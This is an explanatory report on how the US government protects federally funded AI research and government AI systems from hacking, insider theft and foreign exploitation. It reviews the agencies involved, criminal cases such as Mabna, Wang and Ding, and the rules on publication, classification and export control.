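# Protecting federally funded AI research and government AI systems from cyber attack and foreign exploitation

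## What the government is protecting and who is responsible

The United States government funds artificial intelligence (AI) research, and its agencies use AI in their own work. Federal agencies had about $4.2 billion for AI research in the 2025 budget year, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for 2026, but the final budget may differ. Most scientists who receive this money intend to publish their findings. Foreign governments want some of these findings, preferably before publication, and they and other attackers also have reasons to break into agencies' AI systems.

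The protective measures come from two fields, cybersecurity and research security. Cybersecurity is the defence of computers, networks and data against intruders. Research security is newer, and Congress has never defined it in law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). The working definition, from White House guidance, is safeguarding research against misappropriation, related breaches of research integrity, and foreign government interference. The two fields overlap a good deal, because a visiting researcher and a hacker abroad can copy the same files.

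### Models, training and weights

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs it on example data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model can take thousands of specialised chips and many weeks.

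Copying the finished weights takes no longer than copying any other large file. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further, which changes how it behaves. Some developers release what are called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from the internet. The developer cannot retrieve the weights after releasing them.

### Four kinds of asset

Unpublished results and data are the draft papers, unfinished code, failed experiments and datasets that a project produces while it is still running. Universities hold much of this material, and national laboratories and contractors hold much of the rest. GAO's *Research Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, explains that federal grants reach scientists through their institutions. The files are therefore usually on campus machines that the government neither owns nor runs. Little of the university material is classified,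 meaning that the government has formally marked it as secret because its release would damage national security. Some of it is sensitive for a different reason, such as patient records, and some is valuable only because nobody else has it yet, so stealing it gives the thief a head start.

Published findings differ because they are no longer secret. Federal agencies must require grantees to make their papers and supporting data freely available without delay. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, classification is the proper tool if the government wants to prevent publication of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Protection therefore depends on the decision to publish, which nobody can reverse, and on preventing tampering with the released data and code that other people build on.

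Trained models and code are harder to categorize. Universities and national laboratories train models with federal money, while companies train their own and sell the government access to them. A model can be public, commercially confidential or classified, and its status can change. If a contractor further trains an open-weight model on secret intelligence reports, the new weights need about as much protection as the reports, because models can reproduce parts of their training data.

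The national laboratories' share of this material is likely to grow. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the Energy Department is connecting its supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific datasets into one platform, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Having these resources in one place helps scientists, but it would also help an intruder. The White House has also asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the department's Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to Buntz's *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (2026).

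Finally, the government protects the AI systems it uses. A system includes the model, the databases it reads, the software it can operate and the staff who act on its output. These systems run on agency or contractor computers. Civilian systems are mostly unclassified, though they may handle tax or health records. Military and intelligence systems often run on national security systems, the government's term for computer systems that handle classified information or directly support military or intelligence work.

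Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which they had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%. Both have roughly the same total for 2025, so they must use different counts for 2024. Brookings also warns that agencies compile these lists themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include. The public lists also exclude classified systems.

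### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security specialists classify the harm from an attack by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, and a laboratory loses it when an outsider copies the weights of an unreleased model. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or a system without permission. An attacker who adds doctored images to a training set, so that the finished model mistakes one type of vehicle for another, damages integrity without stealing anything. Availability means that data and systems can be used when people need them. If criminals lock up a university's computing cluster halfway through a training run, the researchers can't continue their work, even if the data is intact and still secret.

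Public debate about foreign exploitation is mostly about confidentiality. For published datasets and for systems in use, integrity can easily matter more.

### Who does what

No single body is in charge. The table lists the main bodies responsible and each one's AI research funding in 2025, where the National Science and Technology Council lists any. The amounts combine funding for programmes devoted to AI with the AI share of other computing programmes.

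| Body | Job | AI research, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president on science and coordinates research policy, including research security, across agencies | – |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Funds basic research outside medicine; largest federal funder of university computer science | $890 million |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Funds medical research | $1,265 million |
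| Energy Department | Runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and maintains nuclear weapons | $646 million |
| Department of War ("the Pentagon") | Funds military research, some of it at universities, and fields military AI | $855 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Writes technical and security standards; its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models | $56 million |
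| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Leads the defence of civilian agencies' networks and advises everyone else | – |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Sets protections for national security systems and gathers foreign electronic intelligence | – |

NIH's first place is a bit misleading because over three quarters of its figure is an estimate of the AI portion of work in other categories, chiefly large-scale data analysis. The Pentagon leads in programmes devoted to AI, with about $754 million. It also accounts for 62% of the money requested for all federal research for 2026. (The Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025; the Congressional Research Service describes it as a "secondary" designation.)

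OSTP, the coordinator, is tiny by comparison, with a budget of about $8 million and an estimated 33 full-time posts, so it writes guidance and leaves the funding agencies to apply it. The agencies pass most of the daily work to universities. CISA can order civilian federal agencies, but not universities, to fix a security flaw. CAISI is also small. The House Science Committee reports that the administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, partly to examine American and foreign models for vulnerabilities and threats to national security.

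### The August 2026 strategy

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) currently sets out what all these bodies are supposed to do. The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on research and semiconductors, requires such a document after each National Security Strategy. The 2026 strategy is the first under this title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*). In a post quoted by MeriTalk, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, said the aim was to direct more American research towards military capabilities, homeland defence and economic security.

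The White House wants national security science to be focused, resilient, agile and secure. Focus means concentrating on battlefield advantage, threats to the homeland and contests that suit American strengths. Resilience requires agencies to rely less on fragile supply chains and to lead in fields where a foreign breakthrough could be a harmful surprise. Agility means faster funding and purchasing, with less regulation. Security, which has its own chapter, means protecting research from "foreign theft, diversion, and exploitation".

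Most of what that chapter contains on research security concerns people and money. The White House plans to:

- track who receives federal research money, directly or indirectly;
- prohibit fundamental research funding to high-risk entities, including companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies;
- vet research proposals automatically, and monitor funded projects continuously "where appropriate";
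- give research centres more counter-intelligence support;
- set cybersecurity guidelines for researchers and their institutions;
- replace the agencies' various reporting forms with universal ones, and share information between agencies more efficiently.

The administration intends to strengthen the committee that screens foreign investment in American companies, and to keep adjusting its limits on American investment abroad in fields such as AI. It also plans to update export controls, which require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go to foreign countries or persons, and to drop controls it considers outdated. The government protects Americans' bulk personal data partly because foreign actors could use it to train AI.

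The White House intends to take these research security measures but sets no deadlines and does not name an agency responsible for each. Its example of protection tailored to a particular field is a team of quantum scientists and security officers under the FBI. The chapter describes no equivalent team for AI. The closest measure elsewhere in the document is a planned centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about threats to AI security.

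AI nevertheless ranks at or near the top of the government's technology priorities. CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* reports that an appendix updates the list of critical and emerging technologies, which now has 14 areas, down from 18 in 2024. One of the 14 is "Artificial intelligence and autonomy." AI is also one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea warfare and space, and one of three fields the White House calls potentially transformative, along with biotechnology and quantum information. The White House includes AI because, it says, approaching or reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most intellectual work that people can) could bring fundamentally new opportunities and threats.

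The AI entry has twelve subfields, from foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) to swarms and autonomous command and control. Two bear directly on protection. "Interpretability and control" covers understanding what happens inside a model and keeping its behaviour within bounds, and "adversarial robustness and AI security" covers withstanding deliberate attempts to fool or subvert it. Both replaced broader wording. Mugglehead's *White House cuts data centers, batteries from critical technology list* (2026) found that the 2024 references to responsible AI and AI assurance had gone. The document never mentions open-weight models, as The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* observed. This is a curious gap, given the strategy's emphasis on who obtains American technology.

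Agencies consult the list when they set research budgets, write export controls and review foreign investment. Listing a field is therefore likely to bring it both more money and more scrutiny, although it does not restrict anything by itself.

### The cost of protection

According to the Congressional Research Service, restrictions meant to strengthen national and economic security may slow discovery and technological progress, and slower progress can itself weaken security. This problem is older than AI. Scientists check each other's work by reading it and trying to repeat it, and they build on what others release. They also move between countries. The Research Service cites an estimate that over 20% of American workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and over 20% of graduates in those subjects, were born abroad. Rules that make foreign-born researchers feel unwelcome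 could drive away some of the people the country most needs.

Officials counter that rivals, above all China, use this openness to get the benefits of research without paying for it, and offer less in return. Current policy monitors researchers' relationships and behaviour but doesn't restrict the content of fundamental research, which eases the trade-off between openness and security without removing it. In one example from the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* (2026), making grant holders update their disclosures every quarter might reveal a risky affiliation sooner, but agencies, universities and researchers would all have to pay for the extra paperwork.

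The White House also has competing goals. In its strategy, it promises continuous monitoring but also says it wants to attract "top-tier global talent" and roll back over-classification. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) describes the passage on talent as a departure from the 2025 National Security Strategy, which had presented global talent as undercutting American workers.

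The trade-off between security and open science varies across the four kinds of asset. Restricting access to the weights of a targeting model does almost no harm to open science. Withholding a paper on how to train models more cheaply could do a great deal of harm, and may add little security if a foreign group is a few months from the same idea.

### What is different about AI

The result of an AI project is often code and weights, so a thief who copies those files has nearly the finished product, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still needs the alloys, the machine tools and people who know how to use them. The AI thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the original developer needed to train it. Copying the files costs almost nothing, and the owner still has the original and may never notice the theft. Similarly, publishing an AI paper with its code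 and weights gives readers a working tool as well as the idea.

The other difference is that industry now does most of the leading work. It produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and number of weights. Federal grants mainly fund open research, while many of the secrets most worth stealing belong to companies. Conditions on an NSF grant do not bind a company that has no grant, so the government has to protect those models through its contracts, export controls or the companies' own interest in guarding their products.

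## How foreign states obtain American research

A foreign government can lawfully obtain most federally funded AI research by reading what has been published. The criminal cases concern unfinished work, unpublished data and commercial secrets. The government has a different remedy for each of the four kinds of conduct that public debate often groups together as theft.

| Conduct | What happens | Usual response |
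|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone takes files, samples or unpublished ideas without the owner's permission | Prosecution, if investigators find out |
| Breach of contract | A researcher breaks the terms of a grant, a job or a data licence | The funder or employer ends the agreement and recovers money |
| Undisclosed ties | A grant applicant hides a foreign post or foreign funding that the agency asks about | Suspension of the grant, sometimes a ban from federal funding |
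| Lawful use of open results | A foreign laboratory reads a paper and runs the released code | None |

NSF uses four case studies to explain why research security matters, and none of them describes stolen research results. One grant holder apparently hid a foreign post, answered a subpoena with incomplete documents and left the country, and NSF barred the researcher from federal awards for a fixed term. Another went on extended leave, supposedly to visit family, while listed as holding a job abroad, and the university returned the money it had received since the leave began. A third, a professor whose company was funded entirely by federal grants, won funding for research already completed at a foreign institution and meant to spend it on other projects. Because the research had been done overseas, the loss in this case was American money. The professor was convicted of conspiracy, false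 statements and obstruction. The fourth lost awards worth over $1 million for concealing several foreign affiliations, and had also leaked reviewers' names and scores from a scientific association.

### Reading published work

A foreign state can exploit openly published American research if it has an internet connection and scientists good enough to build on the papers, code and weights they find. Citations and downloads make this use fairly visible, but nobody records it as a loss because the researchers published their work for people to use.

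The same worry arose over the Soviet Union. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, describes a National Academy of Sciences panel that studied the problem in 1982. The panel concluded that open scientific communication posed no material near-term military danger compared with the other ways technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that a small grey area of university research might need limits short of classification.

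JASON thinks the principle of unrestricted fundamental research still holds, even though military strength now depends more on civilian technology, including large language models, and academic work is closer to commercial use than it was. China has also become less open. In late 2022 its internet regulator began reviewing major exports of data, and in April 2023 a large Chinese academic database cut off 1,600 institutions outside the mainland from part of its contents. American scientists can reasonably complain that this is unfair, but a Chinese laboratory does nothing wrong by downloading an American paper.

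### Breaking into networks

To break into a university's network, an attacker needs to trick someone into revealing a password or find a flaw that IT staff haven't fixed. The attacker then gets whatever that account or server can access, which may include email, draft papers and the library's subscriptions.

The Mabna Institute case has the largest published numbers. American prosecutors describe Mabna, a company in Tehran, as a hacking business that worked for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and other Iranian clients. In March 2018 the Justice Department charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of documents and data. It said the victims included about 320 universities in 22 countries, 144 of them American.

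In August 2026 prosecutors added eight more defendants, bringing the total to 17, according to Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026). The estimate of stolen data, 31.5 terabytes, and the number of universities barely changed. The number of American companies rose from 30 to at least 42, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges 17 with cyber theft on behalf of Iranian government*. The new charges therefore mostly identify more of the people allegedly involved, and provide little evidence about whether there was a new wave of university hacking in 2026.

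Prosecutors say the founders set up the company around 2013 to assist Iranian universities. Deseret News (2026) reports that the hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts around the world and got into roughly 8,000. Their method, sending emails, was crude, but a success rate of about 8% was enough for it to work at scale. Much of what a professor's login opens is material that other universities pay for, so some of the stolen data was probably published research behind a paywall. The totals cover every academic subject and don't show how much of the data concerned AI.

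No court has tested these allegations, and a trial is unlikely because the United States has no extradition treaty with Iran, as WHYY's *DOJ charges 9 Iranians in massive hacking scheme* pointed out. The Treasury sanctioned Mabna and the nine original defendants in 2018.

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that attackers had sent AI-themed emails to AI specialists in American universities, companies and government. The emails carried software that would give the attackers remote control of a recipient's computer. Proofpoint knew of fewer than ten recipients, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization, and thought the attackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. Other researchers had previously linked the software to Chinese-speaking operators, but Proofpoint did not firmly attribute the campaign to a state, and it published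 no evidence that the attackers had obtained any research.

In July 2025, attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft software that many organizations run on their own servers to store and share documents. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of which it described as state actors. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The department said the attack affected very few of its systems, partly because it used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. Press reports at the time said officials knew of no classified information having been taken, so although the intrusion is well documented, it is weak evidence that research was lost.

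### Insiders who copy files

An employee who steals research already has a password and a reason to open the files, but still needs somewhere to put the copies and, usually, a buyer or a business plan. Insider cases are the best documented because some go to trial, where defence lawyers can challenge the evidence.

From 2002 to 2007, Ji Wang worked at the glass company Corning on an $11.4 million project to develop optical fibres that would make fibre lasers over a thousand times more powerful. Corning funded the project jointly with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which hoped to use such lasers to shoot down drones and missiles. According to the Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*, Wang copied hundreds of unpublished files from the project in July 2016, ten days after applying to the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state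 scheme to recruit scientists abroad. He was also negotiating for tens of millions of dollars from Chinese government bodies, which would have become shareholders in his new company. The authorities stopped him before he could start the company, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage in November 2025.

Chenguang Gong moved more than 3,600 files out of a research company in the Los Angeles area. The files covered technology meant to help the government detect missile launches and protect fighter aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets, and the Justice Department says he received 46 months in prison.

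The best-known AI case involved no federal grant. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

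In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries the longer sentence and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors cited Ding's application to a Shanghai talent scheme, in which he wrote of helping China to match international computing infrastructure. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, found this insufficient and threw out the seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He wrote that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

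Ding received a light sentence of one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on his business network of five Chinese entities, which it could do without having to persuade a judge that the Chinese state was behind the theft (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

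Ding's case is good evidence that an ordinary engineer at a rich and technically expert company could copy secret files for most of a year, but it tells us little about foreign states. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give the files to anyone in it, whereas Wang was negotiating directly with Chinese government bodies. Ding's lawyers also argued that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use the documents for his start-up, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Ding took designs and software for building a supercomputer, not the weights of a model, so whoever received them would still have had to get the chips made.

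### Visiting researchers

A visiting student or scholar needs a place in a research group and usually a visa. The visitor then learns what the group is doing months before it publishes, including the failed experiments and practical tricks that never appear in a paper. Nearly all of this learning is an intended part of the visit. It becomes theft when the visitor passes on code, data or ideas that the group had not agreed to share.

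The line between legitimate sharing and theft is blurry in practice, according to JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019). Research groups often have no written rules about what members may discuss outside the group, and newcomers may not share the unspoken ones. Some JASON members had seen foreign scholars in their own groups pass on sensitive information, though usually nobody could say what rules had applied. JASON also thought that intelligence and law enforcement officers had misread some cases as theft when the scientists saw ordinary generosity, such as a professor helping a former postdoctoral researcher set up a laboratory in another country.

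Some visitors still face pressure. A scholarship may require its holder to report back on the group's work or risk losing the money. China's National Intelligence Law, as updated in 2017, requires citizens to help the security services when asked, and its wording implies that they should keep that help secret. JASON adds that Chinese scholars in America are typically not acting for their government and don't necessarily agree with it.

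The evidence is mostly anecdotal. The firmest number JASON cites comes from a study that used co-authorship of papers to identify 188 scholars in the United States with undisclosed affiliations to foreign military institutions. The count does not show whether any of them took anything. Some JASON members had also heard of student networks advising applicants not to mention AI and certain other subjects on their visa forms. An applicant might do this to hide a military purpose, or just to get the visa.

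Closing this route by excluding international graduate students would seriously damage American computer science. According to JASON, the subject had 45,970 full-time international graduate students in 2015, compared with 12,539 Americans. Twenty years earlier, the two groups were almost equal in size.

Reviewers, like visitors, see unpublished work. They read papers and grant proposals in confidence, and both NSF and NIH have dealt with reviewers who passed them on. JASON also mentions reports of journals that invite submissions, especially from young researchers, mainly to obtain the contents before publication.

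### Buying the company

Scientists often start companies to develop discoveries they made with public money. A foreign investor who buys such a company, or a large enough share of it, may get its patents, unpublished know-how and staff all at once. The investor needs money, a willing seller and, in sensitive fields, clearance from the federal committee that screens foreign investment.

Foreign companies can also obtain American research legally, as the sale of the battery maker A123 Systems shows. The company grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Energy Department awarded it a grant of up to $249 million for factories. It went bankrupt in 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, bought most of it at auction for about $257 million, and the screening committee approved the sale in January 2013. An American buyer took the military contracts. Nothing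 was stolen, but critics objected that taxpayers had paid to develop technology for a Chinese company, which was a fair complaint about policy.

Small early investments often don't make the news the way large purchases like this one do, and the law requires the committee to keep its case files confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often foreign states obtain federally funded research this way. To catch some of these arrangements earlier, Congress now requires agencies to check the background of firms that apply for the government's small-business research grants, according to the Congressional Research Service.

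### How large the losses are

Nobody has a reliable count of the cases in which foreign states have obtained American research, partly because copying can go unnoticed. Agencies and universities audit researchers only occasionally, and JASON found that they usually discover deception through a tip or while investigating something else. The number of known cases depends heavily on how hard they look. NIH told JASON in 2019 that its caseload of undisclosed conflicts was rising because it was paying more attention to foreign ties, so the rise doesn't show whether such conflicts had become more common.

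Putting a value on a known theft is no easier. Prosecutors in the Mabna case cite $3.4 billion, but The Daily Wire describes this as what American universities spent to license and obtain that kind of material. The universities did not lose that sum, since they still have the material. In the laser case, one could use the project's $11.4 million cost or the tens of millions that Wang hoped to raise. The restitution in Gong's case was $77,408. These figures measure different things, and none measures the damage to the United States.

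The damage depends on what the taker did with the research and how soon the taker could have obtained the same results another way. The FBI warned in 2015 that theft from a university could make years of work obsolete. That is plausible when a company or an agency is paying to be first to market, but much less so for a machine learning result that researchers were going to post online the following month. Usually only the thief's side knows whether stolen files were used, and American intelligence agencies keep what they learn about it secret. JASON put the details of its specific concerns in a classified appendix.

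JASON wrote both of its reports at NSF's request. In 2019, after reviewing classified and public evidence, it concluded that foreign influence was a real problem but that its scale and scope "remain poorly defined". It also found "enough verified instances to warrant concern", a finding the Federation of American Scientists highlighted. Deception, such as leaving a foreign affiliation off an application, seemed to be the most widespread form of foreign influence, but JASON had too little data to say how common it was among senior researchers. It advised NSF to treat failures to disclose much like other scientific misconduct, and argued against restricting access to whole fields. It also wanted the intelligence agencies to give universities an evidence-based account of the problem's scale.

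By 2024 JASON had taken a harder tone, writing with concern about China's "widespread acquisition of U.S. technology through duplicitous or illegal means." It found that university researchers were less aware of the issue than they should be, but none of its eight key findings gives a figure for the losses. JASON advised assessing projects individually, because two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks, and concentrating on those where a leak would directly and predictably affect national security.

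JASON also doubted that stopping leaks would be enough to keep the United States ahead. China was already producing far more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States, and JASON expected the country's economic and military development to depend increasingly on its own research. If that is right, the share of Chinese progress that comes from American research is shrinking, whatever its original size. NSF still lists a better understanding of the "scale and scope" of the threats among its goals and has started a programme to fund research on the question.

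## The rules that decide what may be published

Foreign states can get most American research by reading it. Keeping some of it unpublished would be the most direct protection, but the government seldom tries to do this. A scientist with a federal grant can normally publish without permission, under a policy the Reagan administration adopted after considering a much stricter one.

### The 1985 directive

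The American Institute of Physics editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* traces the dispute to a 1976 report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board. By 1982, senior officials believed that American science was helping to build up the Soviet armed forces. They wanted tighter controls on scientific papers and even on face-to-face meetings between scientists, and agencies had already begun to restrict the flow of research data, according to the Congressional Research Service.

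The Pentagon and NSF helped to pay for that year's National Academy of Sciences study, and Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. For the small grey area of university research that it thought might need limits, the panel proposed four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- the field was moving quickly from basic science to application;
- it had identifiable military uses, or involved production techniques with both civilian and military uses;
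- the Soviet Union would soon gain a significant military benefit from the knowledge;
- the United States was the only source, or shared the knowledge only with friendly countries whose controls were as good.

The White House initially wanted a broader category. In December 1982, under a study order titled *Scientific Communication and National Security*, it set up a group of officials to draft a policy for "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. Agencies were meanwhile expanding prepublication review, in which an official reads a manuscript before the author may release it. The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report* includes a complaint from early 1985 that the practice had reached several departments. The government was intervening even in cryptography and nuclear energy research it had not funded.

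In September 1985, President Reagan decided the other way. His directive, NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), has no category between open and classified. Research counts as fundamental if its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". Proprietary research and industrial development fall outside the definition because companies and governments ordinarily restrict the results. The test is whether people normally share such results, whatever the subject. A study of turbulence around a missile can therefore be fundamental research, while a minor improvement to a commercial chatbot may not be.

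Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work. It must consider whether classification is needed before making an award, and review its awards periodically afterwards. Agencies may not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

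Scientists were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The exception for statutes is large, since Congress has passed laws on exports, patents and nuclear secrets. A presidential directive also binds only the executive branch, and any president can revoke it.

NSDD-189 remains in effect in late 2026. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed it after the attacks of September 2001, and the Pentagon restated it in 2008 and 2010. In a 2010 memo quoted by the First Amendment Coalition, Ashton Carter, then an under secretary, called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" for control. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2025 that the framework had "largely persisted". The Department of War's guide to reviewing proposals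 (2026) still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research, and the White House wrote in its August strategy that American research "remains open".

Officials have since tightened control over the conduct of research much more than over its reporting. The Department of War now refuses to fund fundamental research done with institutions on a long series of government lists. Congress required part of this ban by statute, which the directive allows, but the department extended the ban to more lists by memorandum. Whether such a funding condition restricts the "conduct" of research is debatable, but researchers who get the money can still publish what they find.

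### Classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the conditions for classifying a research result. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must also fall into one of a few listed subjects, including scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official classifying it must have formal authority to do so and be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

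If an agency classifies a project, only people with security clearances can work on it, in approved rooms and on approved computers, and they can't publish it openly. Many universities therefore refuse classified work on campus or keep it in a separate laboratory. If the agency decides to classify a project before making the award, the university can decline it. Classifying a project halfway through is much more disruptive, because students may already have described the work at conferences.

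NSDD-189 protects publication partly because classifying research is burdensome. An official who is merely uneasy about a paper must either find a legal ground for secrecy and do the work of classifying it, or allow it to be published.

### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that a law, rule or government-wide policy requires people to protect. Agencies used to mark it with more than a hundred different labels and often disagreed about what the labels meant. In 2010 President Obama ordered a single system, and the National Archives now keeps the official list of categories. Those most relevant to AI research include health records, export-controlled information, and technical information that has military or space uses and whose distribution an agency has limited.

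The system covers information that the government creates or holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf. A university that collects its own data under an ordinary NSF grant is usually working for itself, so the data stay outside the system. Satellite images that a university labels for the Pentagon under contract may well be inside it. If they are, the university has to meet federal security standards on the computers that hold the images, and can share the images only for a lawful government purpose.

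This is close to the intermediate category the White House was considering in 1982. An agency still needs an existing law or policy to justify the marking, so it can't control a paper just because the subject looks sensitive. But many of the categories are broad, and cautious contracting staff can apply them to research that was supposed to be open. In 2019 JASON advised NSF to discourage using new categories of controlled information to restrict areas of fundamental research.

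### Approval clauses in contracts

Grants rarely give the government a veto over publication, but contracts often do. The Pentagon has long used a standard clause that forbids contractors to release unclassified information about the contract without written approval. It exempts information that is already public and projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. A defence company that hires a university as a subcontractor usually passes the clause on, so the university has to ask for that determination before it signs.

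The Pentagon has long used budget categories to decide which projects qualify as fundamental research. Soon after NSDD-189, it proposed to count both basic and applied research at universities as fundamental, but only basic research in industry, according to *Militarily Critical Technologies List*. Carter's 2010 memo kept roughly this division, but allowed restrictions on the rare applied project at a university that is likely to reveal the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods unique and critical to defence, provided that the contract records them. Building and demonstrating prototypes is funded under later budget categories, and that work is not presumed to be open.

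Universities try hard to remove clauses that require a sponsor's approval to publish, partly because doctoral students have to be able to publish their theses. They usually let a sponsor read a manuscript for a month or two to look for patentable inventions or its own confidential information. A right to delay publication briefly for those purposes doesn't affect the project's exemption from the export rules, but a right to refuse publication can end it.

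### Export controls and foreign colleagues

The Commerce Department licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, and the State Department licenses exports of arms. Both also control technical knowledge and software. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the government uses classification to restrict fundamental research results, and a combination of classification, export controls and arms rules to restrict advanced technology.

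Commerce's rules contain two exemptions that matter to researchers. The exemption for published information covers technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, such as material from a journal, an open conference or a public website. It also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that authors send to co-authors or reviewers with the intention of publishing them. Some encryption software must meet extra conditions.

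The exemption for fundamental research protects results before publication if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The State Department's version covers only research at accredited universities in the United States.

The export control exemptions for university research are in the departments' regulations, not in NSDD-189, which never mentions export controls. Officials could therefore narrow the exemptions without changing the directive. COGR, an association of research universities, read NSDD-189 too generously in 2001 when it took the directive itself to exclude university research from export controls.

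The exemptions cover knowledge and software but not physical goods, so a laboratory may need a licence to send a drone abroad even if it has published the design. They also cover only what the research produces, so a confidential chip design that a company lends the laboratory remains controlled.

If a researcher in Ohio shows controlled source code to a visiting Iranian student, or explains controlled technology to her, the law treats this as an export to Iran, called a deemed export, even though nothing was sent abroad. The rule does not apply to U.S. permanent residents or people with refugee status. For other foreign nationals, the Commerce Department generally treats the export as going to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

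Few university AI groups need such licences, partly because most machine-learning methods are not on the control lists and partly because fundamental research is exempt. But if a university accepts an approval clause in a contract, the project may no longer count as fundamental research. The university would then need a licence before certain foreign students could see any controlled technology in the project. It would have to obtain licences, move students off the project, or turn down the money.

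### Secrecy orders on inventions

Patent applications face another check under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which requires the Patent Office to show sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights and go to prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

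The government can impose secrecy orders even on inventions made entirely with private money, which makes them unusually powerful. The inventor can claim compensation. But the orders apply only to inventions that somebody tries to patent, and many AI researchers post a paper and its code instead. The risk is greatest for a university that wants patents abroad. Most countries won't patent an invention that the inventor has already published, so the university files first, and a secrecy order could arrive while the paper is still under review.

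### Free public access

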